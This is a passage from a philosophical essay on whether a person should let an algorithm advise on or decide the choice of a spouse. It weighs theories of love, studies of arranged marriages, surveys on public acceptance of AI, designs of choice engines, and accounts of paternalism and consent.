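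Harry Frankfurt gives a different explanation in *The Reasons of Love* (2004). He argues that love need not be a response to value the lover finds in the beloved. Parents' love makes their children precious to them, and it doesn't depend on comparing them with other children and finding them better. If love creates the value, Mark's higher score gives the woman no reason to love him. Frankfurt warns that romantic relationships are a poor model of love because they involve so much else, so applying his view to husbands goes somewhat beyond his main case.

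The two explanations differ on whether love can be mistaken. Kolodny can say that a woman has no good reason to value a relationship with a man who despises her. Frankfurt holds that the man's lack of good qualities doesn't make her love a mistake, although it may make loving him very bad for her.

Both explanations deal with trading up, but neither gives much reason to keep the algorithm from choosing the partner in the first place. How a couple was introduced need not be why they love each other. Two people may have met because a teacher seated the class in alphabetical order, but they don't love each other for their surnames. If Google introduces a woman to John and they come to love each other over several years, on Kolodny's view those years are their reason for loving each other. On Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter what caused the love.

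The argument from love therefore counts against some uses of a score much more than others. It gives the woman no reason to refuse an introduction, but once she loves someone, she has reason to switch the search off and to be suspicious of a program that keeps reporting better matches. The argument also raises a problem for binding delegation. If she has agreed to marry whomever the program picks, she must commit herself to John before they have any shared history to value, and she might never come to love him.

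### Evidence from arranged marriages

Parents and matchmakers have chosen spouses for other people for centuries, so arranged marriages offer some evidence about what happens when people don't choose their own partners.

*Relationship Outcomes in Indian-American Love-Based and Arranged Marriages* (Regan, Lakhanpal and Anguiano, 2012) surveyed 58 Indian people living in the United States, 28 in arranged marriages and 30 who had married for love. The researchers measured satisfaction, commitment, companionate love (affection and closeness) and passionate love. Both groups gave high ratings, and the researchers found no difference between them on any of the four measures. But with groups this small, they could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, about three quarters of a standard deviation. The result makes it unlikely that arranged marriages in this community were much less loving,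 but it doesn't show that they were equally good.

Xu and Whyte (1990) got a different result in *Love Matches and Arranged Marriages*, which used a survey of nearly 600 women in Chengdu, China. Women who had chosen their own husbands were more satisfied with their marriages than women in arranged marriages, however long they had been married. This study was about ten times as large and drew on a random sample of the city's women, so it is the stronger evidence. But it included only wives. Arranged marriage had also become much rarer in China over their lifetimes, so the women in arranged marriages tended to have grown up in an earlier period than the others.

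Selection could distort either comparison. People who accept an arranged marriage in the United States, where it is fairly easy to refuse one, are likely to trust their families and approve of the custom. People who would have hated it have mostly married someone else, which makes arranged marriages look better. Divorce could make love matches look better instead. If unhappy couples who married for love tend to divorce, while those in arranged marriages tend to stay together, a survey of married people will miss more of the failed love matches.

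"Arranged" can also mean very different things. In some families the parents suggest several people, and their son or daughter meets them and may turn them all down. In others the parents decide, and the bride may hardly know the groom before the wedding. The first practice is like an algorithm making a shortlist, and the second is like one deciding against the person's will, or close to it. A right to refuse might explain why the Indian Americans with arranged marriages seemed to do as well as the others and the women in Chengdu did not, but the studies also differed in country, decade and size, which might explain it instead.

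A right to refuse also preserves some of the representative value of a choice. If a woman has met John and accepts him when she could have refused, he learns something about what she thinks of him. He learns less if refusing would have meant a quarrel with her whole family.

These studies can't measure v. They measured how satisfied people said they were, and a woman could be very happy with the husband her parents found and still wish she had found him herself. The studies can test a separate claim, that people are unhappy in marriages they didn't choose. They give that claim little support where people can refuse a match, and somewhat more where people may not have been able to refuse.

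Parents are also an imperfect stand-in for an algorithm. When a daughter accepts the man her parents suggest, she may be expressing trust in them and a wish to keep the family close. Accepting a program's suggestion has no such meaning. She might therefore lose more representative value by leaving the choice to an algorithm than by leaving it to her parents, even if both found her the same man.

### What people judge acceptable

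Americans mostly dislike the idea of letting AI choose their partner. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people in the United States to rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Relying only on AI to find and select a romantic partner averaged 2.65. Each participant rated only 12 of the 100 uses, so about 70 people rated this one.

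They found AI more acceptable for some important personal decisions than for others. Using it to decide where to live and which home to buy scored 4.36, slightly on the acceptable side. Following its relationship advice without consulting a human scored 3.52. Relying on it to decide which friends to keep scored 2.21, even lower than relying on it to find a partner. This fits the idea that making one's own choice matters most when choosing another person.

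The low score for partners could also mean that people doubt the algorithm would work. Eriksson and colleagues asked participants which of five qualities each use had. For finding a partner, 75 per cent ticked "risky" and only 26 per cent thought it would benefit anyone. Yet 79 per cent thought it risky to rely on AI to manage their personal finances, and that use scored 4.25. The two uses differed most in how unnatural they seemed. Sixty-one per cent called it unnatural to rely on AI to find a partner, compared with 7 per cent for finances.

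The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts how acceptable people find a personal use of AI from the share who tick each quality for it. For finding a partner, the formula gives about 2.5, close to the actual score. If everyone thought the algorithm was beneficial and nobody thought it risky, with the other shares unchanged, it would give about 5.3, well into the acceptable half of the scale. This suggests that much of the opposition is about q rather than v. The evidence is weak because the formula describes how forty uses differed in one survey, and can't show how people would react to an algorithm that had been shown to work.

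A larger survey found opposition to a more modest use of AI. The Pew Research Center questioned 5,023 US adults in June 2025 (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Of these, 66 per cent said that AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love (Axios, *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything*, 2025), while 18 per cent would accept some role (KnowTechie, *Americans want AI out of their dating life and religion*). People who want AI to play no role in judging couples presumably don't want its advice about them either. By comparison, 74 per cent wanted AI to have at least a small role in forecasting the weather.

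The symbolic value of choosing a partner depends on what people in the chooser's society expect, so majority opinion bears on it, though it can't settle whether a particular woman would be wise to defer to an algorithm. Many people would probably think less of an American woman who let AI choose her husband. This could change as people get used to the technology. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use of AI generally considered it more acceptable, although this may be because people who already approve of a use are more likely to try it.

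Participants were even harsher about citing an AI's advice to justify a personal decision. This use, illustrated by "I'm breaking up with you because my AI recommended it", scored 2.08. Only 5 per cent saw any benefit in it, and 81 per cent said it reduced accountability, a higher share than for any of the other 99 uses. The person being left wants to know why their partner no longer wants to be with them, and an AI's recommendation doesn't explain that.

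## The case for an algorithm that advises and a person who decides

A woman who takes both of these cases seriously can compromise by asking Google whether to choose John or Paul and then making up her own mind. People who favour advisory use claim that it lets her benefit from the accuracy gap (q − p) without losing the value of choosing (v).

With the earlier numbers (p = 0.55, q = 0.65, L = 100) and v = 15, choosing alone is worth 70 units and handing over the choice is worth 65. If she could follow the advice and keep all of v, she would get 80, which is why having the algorithm only advise is attractive.

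But she gets the full 65 only if she follows the algorithm's advice whenever they disagree. If she always does that, she may not keep all 15 points of v. Let w be the part she keeps. Always following the advice is then worth 65 plus w, so with these numbers it beats choosing alone only if w is more than 5, or a third of v.

### If she always follows the advice

Imagine two women who have always followed Google's recommendations, and who each marry John on its advice. The first would have married Paul just as readily if Google had named him. The second spent six months getting to know John and would have turned him down if she had found him cold. Their records are identical, but only the second woman's acceptance gives John good evidence of what she thinks of him.

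The representative value of a woman's choice therefore depends on what would have made her refuse, and so does whether she exercised judgement in Mill's sense. The second woman had to judge John for herself, even though she ended up agreeing with the algorithm. Symbolic value is less at risk, because nobody took the decision away from either woman.

So a woman can keep some of v even if she has always followed the advice, but she keeps much more if she would sometimes refuse it. Since refusing at random would make her choices less accurate, the compromise works best if she refuses rarely and for reasons she is good at judging. She is probably a better judge of whether she finds John cold than of whether they will still be married in twenty years.

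### First's reply to Harari

Daniel First defended a limited role for algorithms in an essay answering *Homo Deus*. He discussed the essay in a 2017 interview with Columbia University, where he was studying data science. He gives two reasons why people won't let algorithms make their major decisions.

First, he said, people have no good reason to trust algorithms, because companies design them to make a profit. Facebook, for example, personalises its news feed to keep people on the site, not to make them better people. Second, he argued that the factors in most life decisions are too particular to learn from data. Prediction works well over short periods, for stable things in a fairly unchanging environment, such as whether a bank customer will close an account within a year. Forecasting whether someone will be happy as a doctor in ten years is much harder, because people and societies change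 and so much depends on that person's family, friends and community.

First expects algorithms to help people consider the most relevant options before others and notice information they would otherwise miss. He wants people to keep making the decisions themselves, and he told Columbia that a world in which people made life decisions on algorithms' advice would be "dystopic". His preferred algorithm would therefore do less than Harari's Google, which recommends John.

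The profit argument also counts against this smaller role. A company that would name the wrong husband for money could also put the wrong men at the top of a shortlist. A woman can check a fact the algorithm gives her, such as that Paul has been married twice, but she can't easily check its ranking of fifty thousand profiles.

His argument about particular circumstances supports a smaller role for the algorithm, because ruling people out takes less knowledge than picking the best one. A program can put men who never want children at the bottom of the list for a woman who wants three without predicting forty years of marriage, but someone has to specify what the list is for. First described a hockey league that asked his friend for an algorithm to produce the best game schedule but didn't say whether "best" meant less travel for the players, more revenue for the league or more enjoyment for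 the fans.

Both of First's reasons depend on the claim that the algorithm is not a trustworthy and better judge. If someone built one that was, neither would be a reason for her to keep the decision.

### How a choice engine works

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more optimistic about what algorithms could do, but still wants people to decide. He is known for defending nudges, which influence what people choose without removing any options. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "choice engines", which take some information about a person and return one or more recommendations.

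The engine begins with what the person tells it. Someone buying a laptop might say it must cost less than $1,200, weigh less than three pounds and run for eight hours. The engine can also use what similar people have chosen, or information an institution already has, as when an employer picks a pension plan based on an employee's age.

It then corrects for what the person doesn't know and for predictable errors. Sunstein concentrates on present bias, which is giving too little weight to the future. A buyer might turn down a car that costs $800 more today but saves $8,000 over its life. He cites Gillingham and colleagues, who found that car buyers treated a dollar of discounted future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. His list also includes unrealistic optimism, loss aversion and paying attention to only some of a product's features. He calls the harms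 that people impose on their future selves "internalities".

Personalising the advice matters because the same intervention can help one person and harm another. Sunstein reports that graphic warnings on sugary drinks have less effect on people with poor self-control, who need them most, than on others. The average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see the warnings. An algorithm could in principle show them only to people they would help.

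Finally, the engine presents its results and leaves the person free to refuse them. It might label three cars Good, Better and Best and explain the ranking, or label one "Best For You" and show the others on request. Sunstein's moderately paternalistic version might ask "are you sure you want to?" and require several clicks before someone could choose a pension plan with high fees. His highly paternalistic version might go beyond advice and forbid every plan except the one it selected.

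Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, emphasises that the liberal defence of free choice by Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek rested partly on arguments about knowledge. He argues that these engines can supply knowledge that people lack and correct their biases, while respecting their autonomy and dignity by leaving them free to choose. He therefore holds that AI can be liberal, though he doesn't claim that it always will be, since self-interested companies could use the same engines to exploit people's biases. He wants the law to guard against deception and manipulation.

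### When the option is a person

Sunstein's worked examples are laptops, dogs, cars and pensions. *Brave New World?* mentions romantic partners only in a list of things an engine might help someone choose, along with shavers and shoes.

In the car example, a bias is fairly easy to tell from a taste. The buyer loses $8,000 to save $800, so unless she likes something else about the cheaper car, she has made a mistake by her own standards. Telling the two apart is much harder if she prefers Paul's looks to John's steadiness. Figures on how long marriages last, like Google's statistics in Harari's scene, can't show that she is wrong to enjoy looking at him.

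Unlike a car, a potential spouse can also refuse. If ten thousand people accept a recommendation to buy a Toyota, the company can build more of them, but if an engine recommends John to ten thousand women as Best For You, at most one of them can marry him. John will want advice too, and the best wife for him may be a woman who would be better off with someone else.

Sunstein allows engines to account for "externalities", the costs a choice imposes on other people. For cars, he supposes that a ton of carbon emissions does $100 of damage, which the engine can add to the price. Nobody has a comparable figure for the harm John would suffer if he married a woman who would rather have married Paul.

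Even a small obstacle is more intrusive in a relationship than in a financial decision. A pension website that asks "are you sure?" is at worst a nuisance, but an app that asked a woman the same question whenever she wrote to Paul would be interfering in her relationship with him, and he would have good reason to resent it.

### Free to refuse, but less able to

*Brave New Nudge*, Cosmos Institute's reply to *Liberal AI*, is mainly concerned with the harm choice engines could do if they work. It uses Mill's argument that people develop their judgement by choosing. A woman who accepts an engine's choice of car without weighing the options may get a better car, and doing so once hardly matters. If she does the same with every important decision for ten years, she will still be free to refuse the engine's advice, but she may no longer have the judgement to know when she should.

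The essay distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, deciding for oneself what to want. A choice engine could increase agency while reducing autonomy. The loss of autonomy would also reinforce itself, because the better the engine chooses compared with the woman, the more sense it makes for her to defer, and the more she defers, the worse her own judgement becomes.

Suppose that years of deferring to the algorithm lower her own chance of picking the better man from 0.55 to 0.50. The gap between her accuracy and the algorithm's grows from 10 percentage points to 15, which makes the case for deferring look stronger even though the algorithm has not improved. Anyone who cites the gap as a reason to rely on an algorithm should therefore ask how much of it the reliance has caused.

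Cosmos Institute cites Bastani and colleagues (2025) as evidence that this has begun. They found that high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work but 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it. But students do schoolwork often, so they can lose a lot of practice by relying on ChatGPT. Most people choose a spouse once or twice, so one recommendation about John won't do much damage. The worry is more serious if the woman also asks the program whose messages to answer, what to say on a date and whether to forgive Paul for being late.

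Sunstein wants engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. *Brave New Nudge* also objects that the engine necessarily sets this standard itself, so a woman may think she is discovering what she really wants when she is only coming to agree with the engine. "Necessarily" seems too strong, because the car buyer can look at the fuel costs and see for herself that she overlooked them. The objection is much more convincing for a choice between John and Paul, where there is no such check.

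Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, also worries about what happens when nudges spread to every part of life. Sunstein has argued that nudging is unavoidable because every choice has some setting that influences it, and he has counted even a full and romantic moon as part of that setting. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that by that definition an uncharted part of the Amazon rainforest would count as garden architecture. The moon may affect whom a woman kisses, but nobody put it there for that purpose.

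Koralus argues that it is especially hard to hold anyone to account for personalised nudges. Everyone can see a warning label on a soft drink and argue about it in public. If an app showed one woman Paul's profile first and hid it from her friend, neither would know there was anything to argue about. He also thinks a system with fixed criteria invites people to exploit them, as companies already do with search engines. Men who knew a matchmaking engine's criteria would write their profiles to suit them.

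His deeper objection is that a central system limits what people can learn. Its advice depends on a model of how the world works, and the more people see their options through that model, the fewer chances they have to find out that it is wrong. A woman whose program never shows her shy men won't discover that she likes them. If the program hides them from everyone, hardly anyone will produce the evidence that could correct the model.

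Koralus is less convincing when he suggests that nobody would buy an agent that nudged them in ways they disliked, so such nudges make sense only under central control. People pay personal trainers to make them do things they dislike. A woman who has fallen for three charming liars might pay for a program that warned her about the fourth. She would still control that program, whereas much of Koralus's case is about systems that somebody else controls.

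### An agent that asks questions

Koralus wants people to keep using AI advice because he thinks that without it they may be unable to manage the number of choices they face. He proposes an agent that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the central questions and helps them reach a view they can defend. The student may well end up disagreeing with the tutor, and may never find out what the tutor thinks.

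The aim is what Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. He gives the example of someone in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables but sees a banner advertising the area's most popular dish. They order it for fear of missing out, a reason they would reject if they thought about it much. By contrast, Koralus thinks that if a question changes someone's mind by their own standards, the new view is theirs, even if somebody else asked the question.

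An agent of this kind might ask the woman how Paul behaves when she is ill, what she and John argue about, or whether she would still want Paul if he lost his looks, but it wouldn't tell her to choose John. It also wouldn't ask a happily married woman whether she could do better. Koralus says that people enjoying dinner with friends needn't wonder whether lovelier friends are sitting at another table, and the same reasoning applies to her marriage.

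It is uncertain whether such questions would improve her choice. They might help people use what they already know, which the dating students failed to do when they made their forecasts. But some of the reasons people gave the agent would be sincere but unconnected with the choice, as in the experiment with the swapped photographs. Koralus points to a study in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. That is only indirect support, because a preference for Paul can't be shown to be false as a conspiracy theory can.

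If the agent really does know better, the woman also loses something when it withholds its verdict. Suppose its questions raise her chance of choosing the better man from 0.55 to 0.60 and leave v at 15, giving her 75 units. Always following its verdict would give her 65 plus w, which is better only if w is more than 10. The questioning agent therefore suits someone who cares a lot about choosing for herself and would lose most of that value by following a verdict. It should still tell her if it has strong evidence that Paul is violent.

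Questions can steer people too. An agent that asked ten questions about Paul's debts and none about John's temper would be recommending John without saying so. Koralus accepts that a manipulator can look like a philosopher, and says the system must itself be trying to find the truth. He also wants users to own and control it, with strict privacy and several competing agents to choose from.

### Replacing her reasons or adding to them

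Most programs will give a verdict, and the woman then has to decide how to use it. She can let it replace her own reasons, as Raz recommends for legitimate authorities, or weigh it along with them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) defends the second approach for AI systems that are more reliable than their users in some field.

Lange accepts Raz's point that mixing in one's own opinion can reduce accuracy, but he thinks AI makes the usual objections to replacement stronger. A system's success may lead people to assume it has considered everything they know. The system may also shape what they see, so that they never encounter evidence against it. If it gives a verdict without reasons, someone who has set aside their own reasons has none left.

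On his rule, the user should withhold or reconsider deference in four cases:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it;
- the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user defers to the system. A supporter of replacement could accept the first three conditions, since each is a reason to doubt that the system is the best available judge. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat the user's own evidence.

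Suppose the woman prefers Paul and the system names John. If its verdict replaces her reasons, she concludes that John is the better choice and is 65 per cent confident of it. If she weighs her own view as well, she has to allow for her 55 per cent chance of being right. Assume that neither man was more likely to be better at the outset, and that her mistakes are independent of the system's. The chance that John is better is then

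(0.65 × 0.45) / (0.65 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.55) ≈ 0.60.

So she still concludes that John is better, though a little less confidently. If she likes Paul for his charm, and the system has already taken that charm into account, her preference may lower the figure by even less. None of Lange's four conditions applies, and she defers.

Now suppose, as before, that she knows about John's gambling and the system doesn't. Suppose this makes her view much more reliable than usual, so that on her evidence alone Paul has an 80 per cent chance of being the better man. Replacing her judgement with the system's still gives her John. Weighing the two judgements together gives John only a 32 per cent chance of being the better man, so she should think Paul is better. Lange's rule lets her reach this conclusion herself, or tell the system about the gambling and ask again. Asking again seems wiser if she can,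 because a woman in love with Paul may be too quick to believe she has found something the system missed.

Lange's rule is about what to believe, and his examples come from fields such as medicine and finance. The woman could accept that John would probably be better for her and still marry Paul. In the case without the gambling, she would give up 20 units on average by marrying Paul, which is more than all of v if v is 15. If v were 40 and she would lose most of it by accepting John, marrying Paul would be reasonable.

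Lange also thinks few current AI systems deserve this much trust. A matchmaking program that nobody had tested over the length of a marriage would fail his first condition, so the woman would not have even a default duty to defer to it.

### Helping her notice when the advice is wrong

Lange's rule works only if she can recognise when she shouldn't defer. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that AI systems often make this hard. A radiologist can see when a patient has moved or breathed during a scan, and knows not to trust the image. AI systems rarely give such warnings and can give wrong answers with high confidence, so people may trust them too much or too little.

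Buijsman and colleagues want designers to protect people's competence and the authenticity of their values. Competence is the skill to make informed judgements, which can decline as people rely on a system. Authenticity is at risk because working with a system may gradually change what people care about without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues don't object to every loss of skill, since a programmer who writes less code unaided but produces better programs with AI may have lost nothing important. They are more concerned when people lose control over their decisions and values, and choosing a husband involves both.

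A matchmaking program could adopt these proposals, though they are for decision-support systems in general and their examples are mostly professional. It could warn the woman that it has data on very few couples like her and John, or that its information about John comes only from his emails. It could also divide the work with her, checking whether both men want children and leaving her to judge whether she enjoys their company.

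They also recommend "choice frictions", small obstacles that make people stop and think. In Sunstein's pension example, the obstacle stood between the employee and the plan that the engine rated as bad for them. A matchmaking program could apply one to its own advice by asking the woman to write down what she thinks of John and Paul before it tells her which to choose.

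## Paternalism, and what a person's consent changes

A program that asks a woman what she thinks of John and Paul before giving its verdict still leaves the decision to her. A matchmaking company or a government could instead decide for her. Whether that would wrong her depends largely on whether she agreed to it, which isn't always clear. She may not know what the company is doing, or she may agree in March and object in June.

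### Four cases

Under Dworkin's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person, is done without their consent, and is motivated only by their own good. An act that fails any of these conditions may still be wrong, but it isn't paternalistic. The table applies these conditions to four cases.

| Case | Interference? | No consent? | Only for her good? |
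|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for advice and gets it | No | No, she asked | Yes |
| The app secretly hides men it thinks unsuitable | Disputed | Yes, she doesn't know | Yes, unless the company is after money |
| She agrees beforehand to marry whomever the program picks | Yes, if she later objects | No when she signs, yes when she objects | Depends on why anyone holds her to it |
| The state assigns her a husband | Yes | Yes | Only if the state has no other aim |

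Requested advice, however blunt, fails the first two conditions. The hidden filter meets the second, because the woman doesn't know about it, but whether it interferes with her may depend on whether she had a right to know about Paul. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin doubts that the father has interfered with anything. A dating company could similarly say that the woman never had a right to see Paul's profile.

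*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader first condition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making. This fits the filter better because the woman thinks she is choosing from all the available men, when somebody has secretly shortened the list for her benefit. She has reason to mind that whether or not she had a right to see any particular profile. Dworkin also mentions a test for nudges, under which a nudge limits someone's autonomy if, on learning about it, she would reject it and it would stop working. If the woman wants three children, a filter that removed men who never want any would probably pass this test, but one that removed men who earn less than she does might not.

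The state's match meets the first two conditions, but it is paternalistic only if the state is acting for her good. A government that assigned husbands to raise the birth rate would not be paternalistic, and most people would think that even worse. When the registry office refuses to marry her to Paul, it also restricts Paul, for her sake rather than his. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, and his example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Paul is in the same position as the manufacturers, although he has only proposed marriage.

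Binding delegation is the difficult case. It isn't paternalistic when she signs, because she consents. If she then meets John, dislikes him and has to marry him anyway, whether it is paternalistic depends on whether her earlier consent still counts now that she objects.

### Is a person in love choosing voluntarily?

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended what he called soft paternalism. On this view, the state may stop people from harming themselves only when they aren't acting voluntarily, or for long enough to find out whether they are. Hard paternalism allows the state to interfere with fully voluntary choices too. The standard example is Mill's. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back and tell him about the bridge, but would let him cross if he knew about the danger and still wanted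 to go. A hard paternalist might go on holding him. (Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, uses the same words differently, calling paternalism hard or soft according to how much it costs people to go against it.)

Someone who wanted to keep the woman from marrying Paul could argue that she is infatuated, so her choice isn't really voluntary. Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree, and he asks for more of it when the possible harm is more serious or harder to undo. Strong emotion can make a choice less voluntary. Marrying the wrong man can do serious harm, although people can undo the marriage, with some hardship, where divorce is available.

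Infatuation might keep her from taking in a fact. If she has seen Paul's bank statements and still insists that he isn't in debt, she is like someone walking onto an unsafe bridge they believe is sound. Infatuation might also make her care less about the debt, which isn't much like the bridge case. She knows what Paul owes and would rather be poor with him than comfortable with John. A friend may think she is being silly, but she already knows everything the friend could tell her.

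If being in love were enough to make a choice involuntary, most marriages in societies that value romance would be involuntary, including happy ones. By the same reasoning, people who marry because they are lonely or want children before forty would be choosing involuntarily, and so would a woman who signs the contract with the matchmaking program a week after a painful break-up.

One way to stop soft paternalism from spreading is to ask whether the person judging her choice of Paul would find the same state of mind worrying if she had chosen John. If she were just as besotted with John and the registry office would marry them without question, the real objection is to Paul, and the appeal to voluntariness disguises hard paternalism.

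Even when infatuation impairs her judgement, soft paternalism justifies only limited interference. The state could make her wait and show her what it knows about Paul. Some places already require couples to wait a few days between applying for a marriage licence and marrying. If she still wants Paul after that, a soft paternalist has to let her have him. Feinberg's view also wouldn't justify giving her John, because finding that she didn't freely choose Paul doesn't show that she chose John.

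### Correcting her means or replacing her ends

Dworkin distinguishes a weak paternalist, who would interfere only when a person chooses bad means to their own ends, from a strong one, who would also interfere when the ends themselves are mistaken or irrational. A weak paternalist may grab a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may grab a man who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous.

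Sunstein's model for correcting how people pursue their goals is a satellite navigation system, which takes the destination from the driver and suggests a route. The problem he sees with forcing cars to take the best route is that some drivers like the scenery or feel nostalgic about the longer road. For those drivers, the route is part of what they want.

Sunstein also imagines a government that has direct access to everything people care about and gives them accurate information on all of it. He thinks such a government would deal only with means and wouldn't be paternalistic at all. Harari's Google is similar, but it also weighs the information and recommends John. Sunstein regards even a label giving a car's fuel costs as slightly paternalistic about ends, because it draws attention to one feature and not others. Telling the woman that looks deserve 14 per cent of the weight is much more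 paternalistic in the same way.

He concedes that the line between means and ends depends on how generally someone describes the ends. If a smoker's end is for their life to go well, banning cigarettes only corrects the means. But if the end is to smoke this cigarette now, the ban overrides it.

Choosing a partner makes this problem worse. Suppose the woman says she wants children and a calm home. John and Paul are then two means to the same ends, and a program that steers her towards John is correcting her choice of means. But if she loves Paul, being with him is itself one of her ends, and choosing John can't achieve it. Most people choosing a partner want both a certain kind of life and a particular person. Early on, when a man is only a profile, he is mostly a means, and a program can rule him out without interfering with her ends. After a year together that is no longer true. The marriage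 may also change what she wants.

Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who developed the idea of nudging together, propose that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is meant to keep the people who design choices from imposing their own ends. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) divides the cases into three categories. In the first, people already have clear preferences and the nudge helps satisfy them. In the second, people have a self-control problem and the nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, people would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or the nudge itself shapes what they prefer afterwards. Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't pick out a single answer in this third category.

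Dating has examples of all three. A woman who wants children is better off, by her own judgment, if the app tells her which men don't want them. If she has resolved to stop seeing a man who lies to her, but she keeps answering his messages at midnight, a reminder of her resolution may help. But when the app steers her to John and she comes to love him, she will say the app did well. If it had steered her to Paul, she might have said the same. Both matches would then meet the standard, so the standard gives the program no reason to prefer either.

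*Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* raises a more general objection. Behavioural economists have found that people often have no stable ranking of the options and form their preferences when they have to choose. If so, there may be no hidden preference for John or Paul that a nudge could uncover by correcting her biases.

The standard is still useful for ruling things out, since a program that made the woman miserable by her own account would have failed her. But her later approval can't replace her consent. If a state married her to John by force and she said ten years later that she was glad, she might mean it, and she might also have had strong reasons to make the best of the marriage. A defender of forced marriage could point to many wives who say they are glad.

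### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly argues that the state should sometimes take bad options away. Almost anyone would stop a man from drinking antifreeze that he thinks is a sports drink, even if he had been told what it was and refused to believe it. Conly thinks many everyday choices are like this. People smoke although most smokers wish they had never started, and years of warnings and taxes haven't stopped them. Evidence of such errors weakens the usual reason for leaving people alone, which is that they are rational adults. In her view, judging someone's abilities accurately is not disrespectful.

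Conly also objects that Feinberg counts as involuntary many things that people do quite willingly while not thinking very clearly. She finds no natural point at which a choice stops being voluntary or a person becomes informed, since people mostly "sort of know" the relevant facts. So she thinks the only way to decide when to interfere is to compare the costs and benefits.

She sets four conditions for a ban. The activity must go against the person's own long-term ends, and the ban must work. The ban's benefits must also be greater than its costs, including the psychological ones, and it must be the most efficient way to get the result. New York's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants is her easiest case. People want to be healthy, nobody has a particular taste for trans fats, and the city had already tried asking restaurants to stop using them.

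Conly doesn't think the state should arrange marriages. She says nobody knows enough to predict which couples will last. More importantly, people in Western cultures value the pursuit of love for its own sake, including the flirtations and break-ups, and would rather risk failure than give it up. An algorithm that knew people better than they know themselves would remove the first reason. The second describes what people in some cultures currently want, and she accepts that this has changed before and could change again. She also holds that no area of choice is off limits in principle. This leaves open whether her conditions could ever allow a state to impose a match.

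The condition about ends is already hard to meet, because the woman wants Paul in particular, whereas nobody has a taste for trans fats. Conly wants the state to help people pursue their own values, but a state could accept every one of the woman's values and still impose its own weighting of them. If she gives looks 35 per cent and the registry office gives them 14, both care about looks, but the office still decides her marriage by its weighting rather than hers.

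An imposed match would also have trouble working. Conly distinguishes between a measure's immediate goal and its ultimate one. A ban on cupcakes, for example, is pointless if everyone switches to layer cake. The registry office can refuse to marry the woman to Paul, but it would need the police to stop her from living with him. It can marry her to John on paper, but that isn't enough to give her a good marriage.

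The remaining two conditions concern losses, which the earlier numbers can illustrate (p = 0.55, q = 0.65, L = 100 and v = 15). With those numbers, the woman lost 5 units even by deferring willingly, and she would lose more if forced. With a perfect algorithm, coercion could leave her better off. But the state has to compare coercion with its best alternative, which is advice. Suppose that 90 women in a hundred would end up with the better man if the perfect algorithm only advised them and, for simplicity, that they would keep all of v. Advice would then be worth 90 plus 15, or 105 units, while coercion would be worth 100 at most. If people ignored the advice, as the restaurants ignored New York's, and only 60 in a hundred ended up with the better man, advice would be worth 75. Coercion would then be better as long as each woman lost less than 25 units by being forced.

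So Conly's conditions rule out an imposed match now, but not in a society with a near-perfect algorithm, stubborn citizens and little interest in romance. They could allow a veto much sooner, because refusing a marriage licence to a man whom the algorithm reliably identifies as violent would leave the woman free to marry any other man and could prevent enormous harm.

Many people will think a theory has gone wrong if it makes forced marriage depend on such sums, which also leave out John and Paul. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) requires the free and full consent of both spouses, with no exception for very good matches. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, agrees with Conly that the test should mostly be human welfare and that some bans are justified. But he thinks people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons that officials don't know about. That reply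 is weaker against an algorithm that knows nearly everything about them. Anyone who wants to rule out forced marriage no matter how much the algorithm knows has to say that consent matters apart from welfare.

### Agreeing in March and objecting in June

Binding delegation seems to avoid all this because the woman consented. Sunstein says that people choose whether to choose, and that if someone would prefer not to, others should be inclined to respect that. By that reasoning, the person who forbids her to delegate is the paternalistic one.

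The usual model for binding oneself is Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax. He told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release, and when he begged, they obeyed that earlier order. Philosophers and doctors now speak of Ulysses contracts. For example, a patient with recurring mania may ask in advance for treatment that they expect to refuse during the next episode.

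Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would change his mind and roughly when the danger would be over, and the plan he was protecting was his own. The woman who signs with the matchmaking program doesn't yet know whom she will have to marry. If she changes her mind in June, it may be because she has met John and found him cold. In that case, the contract would make her ignore evidence about John instead of protecting her judgement from a distorting influence like the song.

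Some romantic promises are much closer to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. A woman who has left a violent man could ask a program to block his messages for six months, even if she begs it to stop. She knows from experience that her resolve weakens late at night. The block is temporary, and it doesn't commit her to another man.

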